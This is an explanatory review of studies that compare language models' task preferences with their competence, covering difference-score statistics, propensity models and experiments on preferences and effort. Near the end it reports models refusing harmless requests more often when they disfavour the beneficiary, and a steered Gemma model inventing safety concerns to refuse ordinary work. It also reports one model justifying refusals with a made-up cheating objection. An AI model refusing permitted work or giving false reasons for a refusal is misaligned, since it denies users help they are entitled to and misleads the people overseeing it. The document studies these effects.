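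The gaps in the invented set are more reliable, because its correlation is only 0.07. If its preference scores also have a reliability of 0.8, the reliability of the gaps is 0.79. Each gap has a standard error of about 0.63, so the gaps for the boiler and the names are more than three standard errors from zero. The other four are within one standard error of zero, so the manager should not draw conclusions from them.

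Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, criticizes the widespread use of differences between measurements taken before and after a treatment. Mohiyeddini accepts, however, that a difference can be reliable if both measures are accurate and the real differences are large compared with the noise. *Beyond classical metrics* points out that the reliability of a difference can be close to zero even with a perfect measure if the true differences barely vary. A model that prefers almost exactly the tasks it does well would therefore produce unreliable gaps, but this would not prove that the measurements were bad.

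The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, an assumption that *The reliability of difference scores when errors are correlated* examines. Suppose the researcher uses the same description of each task to offer it and to assign it. A vague description might make the model both less likely to choose the task and more likely to get it wrong. If the errors correlate at 0.5 in the example above, they account for 0.1 of the observed correlation of 0.6. The true correlation is then 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, instead of 0.75. The gaps are more reliable than the formula implies (a reliability of 0.75 instead of 0.5) because shared errors partly cancel in the subtraction. Writing separate descriptions for the choices and for the graded attempts would avoid the problem.

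### The choice of tasks

The correlation between a model's preferences and its competence depends on which tasks are tested as well as on the model. Suppose the two correlate at 0.6 across everything the letting office does, and a researcher tests only tasks whose preference scores have half the usual spread. If the relationship is otherwise the same, the correlation will fall to about 0.35, an effect called restriction of range.

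Competence can have the same problem. If the model's true success rate is 97% on every task, then with 20 runs per task it will score 100% on about half the tasks and fail one or two runs on most of the others. The researcher could rank the tasks by score, but the ranking would be due to chance. As models improve, they will reach this ceiling on more sets of ordinary office tasks, and researchers will need harder tasks or finer grading to measure the gap.

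Extreme tasks can make preferences and abilities look better matched than they are. Suppose a researcher adds a request to harass a tenant to the six invented tasks. The request has an Elo score of −1,000, and the model always refuses it. If the researcher counts refusals as failures, the ordinary correlation rises from 0.07 to 0.74 and the rank correlation from 0.03 to 0.39, even though the other six tasks are as mismatched as before. Anthropic's task rankings include many harmful requests, so anyone who uses them to study the gap should analyse those requests separately.

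Tasks are also rarely independent of one another. Thirty versions of the alphabetical list are not thirty tasks, because whatever makes the model dislike or fail one version will usually affect the rest. The statistician's measure of this is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gives as

design effect = 1 + c(m − 1),

where m is the average number of items in a group and c is the correlation between items in the same group. Wang and colleagues had 20 office assignments in each sector. If those correlated at just 0.1, the design effect would be 2.9, and all 180 assignments would carry about as much information as 62 independent ones.

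Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a standard error that accounts for such groups. If the scores within each group are perfectly correlated, each group counts as a single observation, and if they are unrelated, the ordinary standard error is correct. However, this adjustment needs many groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested it on simulated questions and found it can fail on small sets, where a statistical model that represents the groups explicitly does better.

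Each model's scores also form a group. Twenty models tested on the six office tasks would produce 120 pairs of scores, but each model contributes six of them, and the models share many preferences. *GYROval* puts the minimum for the usual group-based methods at about 50 groups. With 11 to 20 models, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 8% to 12% of the time, so a barely significant correlation across 20 models is weak evidence.

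### Lessons from research on job fit

Psychologists who study how well people fit their jobs have long used difference scores. They might subtract the variety a worker wants from the variety the job offers, then use the result to predict satisfaction. Edwards (2001), in *Ten Difference Score Myths*, argues that they should stop and that low reliability is only one reason.

A more basic problem is that the difference contains both of its parts. Suppose a researcher uses a model's preference X and competence Y to predict an outcome Z, such as how many complaints each kind of work causes. A prediction from the gap has the form

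Z = b₀ + b₁(X − Y) = b₀ + b₁X − b₁Y.

Using the gap as a predictor forces preference and competence to have equal and opposite effects. In the invented set, the gap has a correlation of −0.68 with the success rate, only because the success rate is subtracted to calculate the gap. If complaints depended only on bad work, the gap would still predict them, and the researcher might wrongly blame the model's preferences.

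Something similar has happened in research on job satisfaction. Studies using difference scores had found that employees were more satisfied when their experience of a job exceeded their expectations. When other researchers analyzed experience and expectations as separate variables, satisfaction depended on experience, regardless of what employees had expected.

Edwards recommends keeping the measures separate and adding their squares and their product:

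Z = b₀ + b₁X + b₂Y + b₃X² + b₄XY + b₅Y².

This is polynomial regression. It includes the difference and the squared difference as special cases, so the data can show whether either is adequate. A later chapter by Edwards, *Polynomial Regression and Response Surface Methodology*, applies it to 358 job seekers who reported the variety a job offered (X), the variety they wanted (Y) and their satisfaction with the job. The fitted equation was

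Z = 5.628 + 0.314X − 0.118Y − 0.145X² + 0.299XY − 0.102Y².

The following table gives the satisfaction it predicts for four combinations, with zero as the middle of each scale.

| Variety offered | Variety wanted | Difference | Predicted satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0 | 5.88 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 5.48 |
| +1 | −1 | +2 | 5.51 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 | 4.65 |

With a squared difference, the two matched jobs would be equally satisfying and the two mismatched jobs equally unsatisfying. The equation instead predicts more satisfaction from a match at high variety than at low variety, and much less satisfaction from too little variety than from too much. It explained only 16% of the variation in satisfaction, and the two terms containing only wanted variety were not statistically significant, so the exact values matter less than the pattern. A preference-competence gap could easily be lopsided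 in the same way, since a model's liking for work it does badly probably harms the office more than its dislike of work it does well.

Asking for the gap directly, for example by having a model rate how far its liking for a task exceeds its skill, does not avoid the problem. Edwards reanalysed data in which workers had rated 13 job features on how much they had, how much they wanted and how large the discrepancy was. If they had worked out the discrepancy by subtracting, the first two ratings would have predicted it almost perfectly, but for a typical feature they explained only 28% of its variation.

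The other shortcut is to sort cases into groups. Edwards estimates that dividing a normally distributed difference into three equal groups loses about 26% of the variance it could explain, which reduces statistical power as much as discarding 28% of the sample. A table that sorts tasks by whether a model likes them and whether it does them well is useful for explaining the idea of a gap, but the original scores are better for measuring it.

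However, polynomial regression needs much more data. Its equation has six coefficients, so with only six tasks it could normally match any set of complaints exactly, and the match would prove nothing. Researchers also disagree about how to interpret its results. In *Toward a Holistic Perspective of Congruence Research With the Polynomial Regression Model*, Yao and Ma (2022) urged caution in citing many published studies as evidence that fit matters. Matta and Frank (2025) replied that Yao and Ma had not tested the kind of fit those studies proposed. By their count, the conclusions differed in 9 of 31 studies, not 28.

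Edwards's criticism is strongest when a researcher uses the gap to predict something else. A manager who only wants to know which jobs to check can reasonably use the gap column, as long as the preference scores and success rates are shown beside it.

### Ability has no upper limit, but a tendency does

A difference score also treats preference and competence as the same kind of quantity, so more of one can make up for less of the other. The two-sided model of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues treats them differently: a tendency helps only within an "ideal band" from l to u, while ability has no such upper limit.

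The model multiplies a rising version of the standard ability curve, σ(a(θ − b)), by a falling one, where θ now stands for the strength of the tendency. This product needs two adjustments because it is too low for narrow bands. With a = 1 and a band from −1 to 1, for example, the unadjusted product gives a language model at the centre only a 53% chance of success.

This makes no sense for many tasks. For example, a model that likes red might have to pick whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight liking for red leads to the wrong choice, so the band is narrow. If the blue pot holds $200, the band is much wider. But a model with no liking for red should get both choices right every time.

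Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore make the curves steeper when the band is narrow and rescale the product so that its peak is always 1. If h is half the width of the band, the full model is

P(success) = σ(a′(θ − l)) · σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′h)², with a′ = a + e^(1/h) − 1.

For a = 1 and a band from −1 to 1, h is 1 and a′ is e (about 2.72). The next table compares the result with the plain product and with an ordinary ability curve of difficulty −1.

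| θ | Ability curve | Plain product | Full two-sided model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

At the edge of the band, success is meant to be as likely as failure, as it is on the ordinary curve when ability equals difficulty. This is only approximately true in the model. With a = 1, the probability of success at the edge is always between 0.50 and 0.57, and the band in the table is the worst case. Both adjustments shrink as the band gets wider.

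To estimate a model's tendency, the researchers gave it a few hundred multiple-choice questions and chose the value of θ that made its pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. GPT-4.1 had set each question's band using written definitions of seven levels, from −3 to +3. The questions were easy so that wrong answers would usually come from the tendency rather than a lack of ability.

They checked the method by instructing twelve models to show each tendency at each of the seven levels. Most estimates followed the instructions closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more. Exceptions included a Nemotron model whose estimated extraversion hardly followed its instructions (0.12). Without instructions, most models were near the middle of each scale, but Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk, close to the risk-seeking extreme.

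### Do tendencies improve predictions?

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then tested whether information about tendencies helps predict which questions a model will get right. They used 360 questions about short passages, half of which could not be answered from the passage. The right response to those was to say so, and a model that tends to give a view regardless will often fail to do that. They rated each question on 18 kinds of ability it might demand, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science, and trained a standard prediction program on the ratings and the model's results. They then added ratings for the tendencies.

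The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that the program gives a question the model got right a higher score than one it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues report that adding tendencies usually raised the AUROC by 0.02 or 0.03, but the average gains across models are somewhat lower. Adding only the tendency to answer without enough knowledge raised the AUROC by an average of 0.016 to 0.019, depending on how the model had been instructed, and adding all four tendencies raised it by 0.003 to 0.020. In 5 of the 27 combinations of model and instruction, the program predicted best from the abilities alone.

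A second test used six ordinary benchmarks, including law school and civil service entrance questions, none designed with tendencies in mind. When the program had trained on questions from all six, adding tendencies made almost no difference (0.0015). When it had to predict results on a benchmark it had not seen, the gain was 0.019, and predictions improved for 10 of the 12 models. This gain is small but probably real (p = 0.007), and it is relevant to employers, who need predictions for new kinds of work.

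These tests are weaker evidence for the two-sided curve than they may seem, because the program could use any pattern in the data, not only one shaped like the curve. All the ratings describe the questions, and the 18 ability ratings measure what a question demands, not how well a model performs. The program learned from a model's past answers how the model handles each demand. The gains show that the ratings of tendencies contain some extra information. To test the curve, researchers would have to compare its predictions with those of a rival formula.

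The four tendencies were a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion and a willingness to answer beyond one's knowledge. Task preference was not among them, and it is also missing from the larger battery that Romero and colleagues released in October 2026. That battery covers 28 propensities, including risk aversion, the need for power, the five main personality traits and values such as tradition. The closest to task preference are intrinsic motivation and the need for achievement, but a model could have a lot of either without preferring notices to lists.

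The battery has not yet produced results about any model. GPT-4o wrote its 8,376 multiple-choice items to fit intended bands, and GPT-5.1 then judged each item's band without seeing the intended one. The judged and intended bands matched exactly on 30.5% of the items and to within one level on 83.2%. Because both raters are language models that used the same definitions, this agreement shows consistency but not accuracy. Every intended band extends to one end of the scale, so no item was designed to detect both too much and too little of a tendency.

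Task preference could still fit the two-sided model if researchers defined it for one pair of tasks at a time. Let θ be a model's leaning towards writing notices over sorting lists. In one item, the list is due today and the notice next week, so the model should start with the list. It can do so despite a mild leaning towards notices, so the band has an upper end, say 1, and no lower end. In a second item the deadlines are reversed, and the band has a lower end of −1 and no upper end. With a = 1, a model with a leaning of 2 would start with the urgent list only 27% of the time but with the urgent notice 95% of the time. A set of such items with different deadlines would show how urgent a disliked job has to be before the model does it first. A manager would find that more useful than a lead of 350 Elo points.

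## Do models prefer the work they are good at?

Two studies have examined both how much models like a set of tasks and how good they are at them, and the results conflict. Hua and colleagues (2024) found no relationship, while Nahum and colleagues (2026) found a clear one. Differences in the tasks and question wording probably explain much of the conflict. Both studies rely heavily on models' ratings of themselves, and neither compares the tasks a model chooses with the tasks it does best.

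### A careers questionnaire for people

Hua and colleagues gave models a widely used careers questionnaire. It is based on the psychologist John Holland's 1959 theory, which divides work, and people's interest in it, into six types. The US Department of Labor uses the same six types to rate the jobs in O*NET, its database of occupations (*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, 2026). Most of the descriptions in this table follow *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), and the examples are items from the questionnaire.

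| Type | Kind of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Practical, hands-on work with tangible results | Build kitchen cabinets |
| Investigative | Research and complex problems | Develop a new medicine |
| Artistic | Creative work with little imposed structure | Write books or plays |
| Social | Teaching, counselling and helping people | Give career guidance to people |
| Enterprising | Persuading, leading and selling | Negotiate business contracts |
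| Conventional | Detailed, rule-governed work with records and data | Record rent payments |

The questionnaire, the short form of the O*NET Interest Profiler, lists 60 tasks, ten of each type, with five possible answers for each task, from "strongly dislike" to "strongly like". A person's three highest-scoring types form a code, and someone with the code SAI (Social, Artistic, Investigative) might consider becoming an art therapist. People are told not to think about whether they have the training for the work or what it pays, so someone who sings badly may still say they would like to sing in a band.

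Holland nevertheless expected interests and skills to develop together. *Exploring the Impact of Occupational Personas on Domain-Specific QA* (2025) reproduces his description of the Artistic type, in which heredity and experience give a person a taste for free, unsystematic activities, along with artistic "activities, competencies, and interests". A child who likes drawing draws more and gets better at it. A language model's developer chooses its training tasks, so there is less reason to expect the model's interests and skills to match.

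### Social and artistic interests, clerical skills

Hua and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google, and two Chinese models, ERNIE 3.5 from Baidu and Spark 3.5 from iFLYTEK. They asked each model to rate each of the 60 tasks in a separate prompt, 20 times in English and then 20 times in Chinese, with settings random enough for the answers to vary. If a model didn't give a rating, for example because it replied that an AI has no feelings, they asked again until it did.

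In English, Social and Artistic tasks scored highest, averaging 4.05 and 4.04 out of 5 across the four models. Investigative tasks averaged 3.77, Enterprising 3.44, Realistic 3.34 and Conventional 3.26. Most of the low scores don't indicate dislike, since 3 means "unsure" and only Gemini's score for Conventional work (2.72) and ERNIE's for Realistic work (2.97) fell below that.

The pattern was fairly stable across four successive versions of GPT-3.5, which all favoured Artistic and Social work. It was less stable across languages. ERNIE strongly preferred Social and Artistic work in English, but in Chinese its scores for the six types of work did not differ significantly.

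The researchers then asked the models to rate their own competence at the same 60 tasks. Three of the four gave their highest ratings to Conventional work, and ERNIE put it second. Artistic work came last or second to last. By these ratings, work on the letting office's rent records would suit the models' skills but not their interests.

Across individual tasks, interest had a correlation of −0.06 with self-rated competence and −0.01 with human experts' ratings of how competent language models are at each task. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero.

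### Problems with the careers study

The prompt for the interest questions told the models to pretend to be human, while the competence questions asked about the model itself. The study therefore compares an imaginary person's interests with a language model's skills, which have little reason to match. Gilg and colleagues found that a model's task choices can change greatly with the character it plays, so the instruction to pretend may have affected the interest scores considerably.

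Many of the tasks also require a body, including all ten Realistic tasks, such as laying bricks and putting out forest fires, and at least four of the ten Artistic ones: playing an instrument, painting stage sets, tap dancing and singing in a band. The models' low ratings for Artistic competence may therefore have little to do with art. A model could be excellent at writing plays and film scripts and still get a poor average for the type because it can't do the physical tasks. And if the imaginary person would enjoy dancing, that task lowers the correlation between interest and competence.

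Both measures of competence are opinions, because nobody asked the models to do any of the work. The experts and the models also answered different questions. The experts were asked how much a language model would help a person with the task, with the top score for a model that improves the result or at least halves the time. An expert might give a model some credit for kitchen cabinets because it can draw up a list of parts, while the model had to say whether it had the physical abilities for the job. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.22, so they share about 5% of their variation, and at least one of them must be a poor measure of competence.

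The correlations also combine all four models and both languages, which can hide a link between interest and self-rated competence within each model. Spark gave the highest interest ratings in English, with an average of 3.91, but the lowest ratings of its own competence. A difference like this between models would lower the combined correlation even if every model gave its highest interest ratings to the tasks it rated itself best at. A separate correlation for each model would have avoided this problem.

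Combining the data also makes the results look more precise than they are. The reported statistics imply 480 pairs of scores (60 tasks × four models × two languages). The experts rated language models in general, so each of their 60 scores presumably appears eight times. With 60 independent tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.01 would run from about −0.27 to 0.24. Tasks of the same type resemble one another, so the true interval is probably wider. The study can therefore rule out a strong relationship between its two measures but not a modest one.

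The paper also contains some small errors that don't change its main result. It gives the confidence interval for the correlation with expert ratings as −0.101 to −0.078, which can't be right because the correlation, −0.012, lies outside it. Recalculating the interval from 480 pairs gives −0.101 to 0.078, so the second minus sign is almost certainly a misprint. The paper also mentions three experts in one place and four in others, and calls one model Spark 3.5 in the text but Spark 1.5 in some of the tables.

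The finding about clerical work is more believable than the correlations, because it agrees with what Wang and colleagues found when models had to do the tasks they chose. The enthusiasm for Social work is more doubtful. One of the Social items is "help people with personal or emotional problems", but Wang and colleagues' models preferred explaining concepts to giving relationship advice. People often say they would like to help others, and a model pretending to be a person may repeat this.

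### Wanting to do a task and being able to

Nahum and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on 1,305 tasks, from writing a mystery story to solving equations. Each model rated its own motivation to do each task out of 100. In a separate session, it rated the task on interest, challenge, value, mastery (confidence that it could do the task) and fear of doing it badly. Then it did the task, and GPT-4o graded the result from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, including accuracy, completeness and creativity.

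The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for groups of ratings that vary together. Interest, challenge and value formed a "want" factor. Mastery and fear, which moved in opposite directions, formed an "able" factor. The two factors had a correlation of 0.66, so models tended to say they wanted to do the tasks they thought they could do.

The paper reports separating the factors with a varimax rotation, which normally produces uncorrelated factors. The 0.66 is therefore probably the correlation between simpler measures, such as the average ratings in each group. Calculating that from the paper's correlation table gives 0.65, so the result seems sound even though the description is incomplete.

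Higher motivation ratings also went with better work. Ratings from before the task correlated at 0.33 with GPT-4o's overall grade, and ratings from after it correlated at 0.41. These correlations are moderate; motivation accounts for 11% to 17% of the variation in grades. The later ratings had an advantage because the model could see its own answer when it gave them.

The closest equivalents in the two studies look like this:

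| Correlation | Hua and colleagues | Nahum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Interest and self-rated competence | −0.06 | 0.60 |
| Interest or motivation, and competence as others rated it | −0.01 | 0.33 to 0.41 |

### Why the results differ

Nahum and colleagues deliberately included tasks that models cannot or should not do: 169 physical tasks, 70 that a model should refuse for legal or ethical reasons, and 83 that are repetitive or exhausting, such as counting from 1 to 1 billion. Some tasks belong to more than one category, so together they make up at most a quarter of the set. Counting to a billion is bound to get a bad grade because the researchers cut every answer off at 1,000 tokens, and the models' stated motivation for it was low.

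Tasks like this can produce the whole correlation even if they are a minority. If a quarter of the tasks averaged 1.6 standard deviations lower than the rest on both motivation and grades, the correlation over the full set would be 0.32 even if motivation and grades were unrelated within each group. This may not be what happened, because the models reported high motivation for at least one task they couldn't do, volunteering at an animal shelter. But Nahum and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could recalculate the correlation without the impossible tasks. The result would be a much better guide to ordinary office work.

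The wording of the questions also made a match between preference and ability more likely. The careers questionnaire includes an instruction to ignore one's training. The question put to the models, "How motivated are you to do the following task?", has no such instruction, and their explanations show that they took ability into account. Typical words in the explanations for very low motivation included "tedious" and "repetitive", but also "capable", "physical" and "illegal". If a model gives a low rating because it can't do the task, the rating measures its ability rather than its preference.

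In Nahum and colleagues' study, the models also gave all five detailed ratings in a single reply, so a generally favourable impression of a task could have raised its scores for interest and mastery together. Consistent with this, one underlying dimension accounts for about 76% of the variation in the five ratings. Hua and colleagues asked about interest and competence separately. But *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) asked models for a similar set of ratings and found that it made no real difference whether the models gave them together or one at a time. So the single reply is probably not the main reason for the higher correlation.

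The grades are another weak point, because GPT-4o graded its own work as well as the other models'. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) shows that LLM judges can make models' self-descriptions look more accurate than they are. For the trait of responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings of the models' behaviour but at only 0.18 with human ratings of the same behaviour, even though the judges and humans agreed reasonably well (0.59). Human graders might likewise have found a weaker link between motivation and quality than GPT-4o did.

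Even when models answer as themselves, their ratings partly follow human expectations about which tasks are motivating. Nahum and colleagues asked 162 people to rate how motivated a typical person, or a typical AI system, would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' own ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with people's ratings for a typical person and 0.39 with their ratings for a typical AI system.

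The 2026 study is the better evidence because it uses grades of real work and correlations calculated within each model. But those correlations would probably be lower if the study included only tasks the model can do.

### Choices, rewards and threats

Nahum and colleagues also tested whether the ratings predict choices. They showed each model 1,500 random pairs of tasks, twice each, and told it to choose one task from the pair and do it. They stopped the output just before the answer began, which the prompt did not reveal. When a model chose the same task both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the alternative. When it switched, the ratings did not differ significantly.

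The link between motivation ratings and choices varied a lot between models. According to the fitted curves, GPT-4o would have about a 75% chance of choosing a task it rated 10 points higher in motivation than the alternative, compared with about 55% for Llama 3.1 8B. A questionnaire about tasks would therefore be a useful guide to GPT-4o's choices among them, but little better than guessing for Llama unless the ratings were far apart.

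The researchers then tried to change the models' motivation by putting one of ten short messages before the task. Eight were meant to motivate the model, for example by promising $1,000 for success, threatening punishment or offering encouragement. The other two were meant to discourage it by calling the task meaningless or the effort futile. The table shows averages over all five models for some of these messages. The last column shows how often the models chose a task with the message over one without.

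| Message | Motivation before the task | Grade (1 to 7) | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 5.41 | 50% |
| Reward of $1,000 | 82.4 | 5.22 | 81% |
| Threat of losing money | 91.3 | 5.18 | not tested |
| Threat of punishment | 87.4 | 4.87 | 62% |
| Effort is futile | 68.1 | 5.16 | 12.5% |
| Task is meaningless | 55.5 | 5.00 | not tested |

All eight motivating messages raised average reported motivation, but none raised the average grade. Only one of the 40 combinations of model and message significantly improved the work: Gemini 2.0 Flash's grade rose from 5.46 to 5.53 when the message described a competition. With a $1,000 reward, models chose the task much more often but did it slightly worse.

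The discouraging messages lowered both motivation and grades. The loss of motivation might have lowered the grades, but the models may just have been doing what the prompt implied. One message told the model that "there is no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction to do less. Answers were 30% shorter after the message that the task was meaningless.

Nahum and colleagues found that models' reported motivation and good work tend to occur on the same tasks, but that raising the motivation doesn't reliably improve the work. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that motivation organizes models' behaviour much as it does people's. The simplest explanation is that both motivation and quality depend on the task. Models report high motivation for clear, feasible, fairly creative requests and answer them well, but do neither for impossible ones.

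### Evidence from newer models

No study appears to have repeated the careers questionnaire on newer models. Researchers still use Holland's six types in work on AI, but mostly to describe people and their jobs. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, for example, includes them among its measures of people's interests, and *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* uses them to compare how exposed different kinds of jobs are to automation.

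Repeating the questionnaire unchanged might not be very useful anyway. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) identifies transparent items as a weakness of tests written for people. A model can easily recognize that "write books or plays" measures artistic interests, and answer to match the character it is playing.

Writing new questions for models doesn't solve the problem by itself. The study of 25 models used 300 items about behaviour that human tests leave out, such as refusing too often or adding unrequested detail, and each model answered every item 30 times. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and human ratings of their behaviour was only 0.09. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports more encouraging results for detailed questionnaires, but only when the model describes itself and acts in the same session.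 In separate sessions, the link disappeared for sycophancy but held for two other kinds of behaviour. Nahum and colleagues' correlation of 0.33 between ratings and work from separate sessions is therefore more informative than the 0.41 from a shared session.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested the question more directly, and their results give less support to the idea that models prefer the work they are good at. They gave 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, questions from 38 tasks in areas such as coding, mathematics and translation. Nearly all the questions had a definite right answer, so the grades did not depend on an LLM judge's taste. After each answer, the model rated seven things from 1 to 10, including its ability, the effort involved and how pleasant the task was.

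Ratings of ability and effort predicted well which answers were wrong. Pleasantness, the rating most like a preference, predicted very little, as did the other ratings related to feelings. Newer models' success was almost unrelated to how pleasant they rated the work, which is a reason not to read too much into Nahum and colleagues' figures. But rating a task as pleasant afterward is not the same as wanting to do it beforehand, and the models never had to choose between tasks. Most of the tasks were also test questions with short answers, so they are weak evidence about work like drafting a notice to tenants.

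Models' choices also provide some evidence. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), models and people repeatedly chose which potion to learn to make. Most of the models tended to choose the same potion again. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B chose simple two-ingredient potions over harder four-ingredient ones more often than people did. If these three succeeded more often with the simple potions, they were choosing the work they did best.

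This was not true of every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose simple potions about as often as people did. In Anthropic's much larger set of everyday tasks, Claude Mythos Preview preferred difficult tasks, on which it would presumably make more mistakes. The answer may therefore differ between models, since a model that prefers easy work would tend to prefer what it is good at, while one that prefers hard work would tend to do the opposite.

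### The missing study

No study has yet taken one set of tasks and the same current models, recorded which tasks the models choose when they have to do the ones they pick, and graded their best work on every task. Wang and colleagues recorded models' choices among office tasks from GDPval, and OpenAI had professionals grade models' work on the same tasks, but neither did both.

At least one model, OpenAI's o3, appears in both sets of data. Someone with the grades for each task could therefore estimate the correlation between o3's preferences and its grades without running new experiments. This first estimate would be rough, because each task appeared in only eight of o3's choices and the two teams may have used different settings.

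Another quick test would be to check, for each of the 1,500 pairs in Nahum and colleagues' data, whether the model chose the task on which it later got the better grade. A researcher would first have to remove the impossible tasks. The test would use actual choices instead of stated motivation, but the models are old and the grades still come from GPT-4o.

A proper study would need about 100 ordinary tasks, all possible for the models. If each task appeared in 20 pairs and the researchers showed every pair in both orders, each model would make 2,000 choices. That is affordable, since Wang and colleagues spent only about $800 to run all 20 of their models. To measure competence, the researchers should assign every task with good instructions and a request for full effort, so that a model's dislike of a task does not lower its score on that task.

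Grading would be the main expense, and may be why nobody has done the study. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would produce 1,000 pieces of work per model for professionals to judge. Using only tasks that a program can check would cut the cost, but these would include many lists and calculations and few notices, explanations or replies to complaints. That would leave out much of the work that models seem to like, narrowing the range of preferences that the study needs to compare.

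## Does a preference change how well a model works?

This question contains three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a model works better on tasks it prefers, so the letting office gets a careful recycling notice but a careless list of names. The second is that a model works better when the result serves something it prefers, as when a good notice would raise money for a cause it ranks highly. The third is that a model refuses more often when it dislikes the task or those it would help.

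Most studies test only one or two of these claims, and which ones depends on what the researchers changed between conditions.

| Study | What varied | What the researchers measured | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slama and colleagues | Who receives a donation | Advice, refusals, right answers | Refusals; better work for a preferred result |
| Zhou and Ackerman | What a sponsor funds if the work wins | Quality of writing | Better work for a preferred result |
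| Gilg and colleagues | An internal preference signal | Choices, refusals | Refusals |
| Nahum and colleagues | The task, and messages before it | Motivation ratings, grades | Better work on preferred tasks, mixed up with difficulty |
| Wang and colleagues | The task | Choices | None directly |

### Advice and refusals

In February 2026, Slama and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models from two companies, which they did not name. Each model compared 72 possible donation recipients in all 2,556 pairs, five times each. In separate conversations, a user announced a $1,000 lottery win and asked which of two recipients should get the money. The models' preference rankings correlated with the rankings from their advice at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

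These figures are less striking than they seem, because the preference question was about which recipient has the most positive impact on the world, and a donor wants to know nearly the same thing. A model that recommends the charity it considers most useful is doing its job as an adviser. The $100,000 request also included an instruction to give more to the "more useful" recipients. So the results show that a model makes similar judgements in different conversations. Users have reason to worry only if those judgements are poor or one-sided.

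The refusals are stronger evidence, because the user did not ask for them. The researchers repeated each donation question until the model answered, up to 100 times, and counted the attempts. All five models needed more attempts when the question involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. When both recipients ranked low, the models refused more often than the two separate effects together would predict.

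Controversy could still explain both the low ranks and the refusals, because controversial organizations may rank low and developers train models to avoid taking sides on controversial matters. The reasons the models gave partly fit this explanation. In three of the five models, 27% to 30% of refusals about the least preferred quarter of recipients appealed to neutrality, compared with 1% to 2% for the most preferred quarter. When these three models refused for the most preferred quarter, they nearly always called the donation a personal decision.

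Gilg and colleagues come closer to showing that preference itself causes refusals, because they changed the preference signal inside a Gemma model and left the request alone. When they lowered the signal, the model began to refuse harmless requests and made up safety concerns to justify refusing. Its compliance fell from 100% to 70% on ordinary requests and to 35% on sensitive ones. Raising the signal increased compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, but raising it strongly sometimes led the model to turn down a task as beneath it. The same kind of steering failed to control choices in a larger Qwen model, so the causal evidence comes from Gemma alone.

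### Right answers for a good cause

Slama and colleagues also tested whether models answer more accurately when a recipient they prefer would benefit. A user in a competition asked for help with a yes-or-no question about a short passage and promised to donate the $1,000 prize to a named recipient. The main set had 9,427 questions.

The results were mixed. Models B and C were more accurate when the prize would go to a recipient they preferred. Model D tended to be less accurate in that case, significantly so on a second, smaller set of questions, and the other two models showed no clear pattern. Model C's correlation between preference and accuracy was 0.64, but its accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred, because a correlation measures how regularly accuracy rises with preference, not the size of the rise. The researchers had decided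 in advance that a positive result in two models would count as weak evidence of a general effect.

The method may also have removed some of the effect it was meant to measure. In an early version of the experiments, the models refused so often, and apparently so much in line with their preferences, that the researchers could not interpret their accuracy. They therefore wrote the opening words of the answer for some models and told the others to begin with a statement of compliance. This deals with the measurement problem, but if a model usually refuses to help a cause it disfavors, the accuracy scores describe only what it does after being pushed past refusal.

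Without these prompts, models A and B answered all the reading questions. Model C refused more often when a low-ranked recipient would benefit (correlation 0.69), Model D refused less often (−0.54), and Model E showed no significant pattern. When the prize would go to a recipient it ranked low, Model C was also more likely to object that helping would be cheating, although the competition's rules were the same for every recipient. A manager who took such an explanation at face value would misidentify the cause of the refusals.

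Longer tasks leave more room for effort to vary. The researchers gave each model tools and web search for 53 research tasks from GAIA, a test of AI assistants, and 16 computer security exercises from Cybench. Each prompt named one of the model's five most preferred or five least preferred recipients, and the model attempted each task five times per recipient. No model did significantly better for the recipients it preferred.

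This is weak evidence that no effect exists. Each model made 1,325 attempts at the research tasks for preferred recipients and the same number for the others. If half of all attempts succeed and the attempts are independent, an experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 percentage points. The security exercises, with 400 attempts per group, have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 10 points. An effect as small as Model C's on the reading questions would almost certainly go undetected.

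### Writing for a preferred outcome

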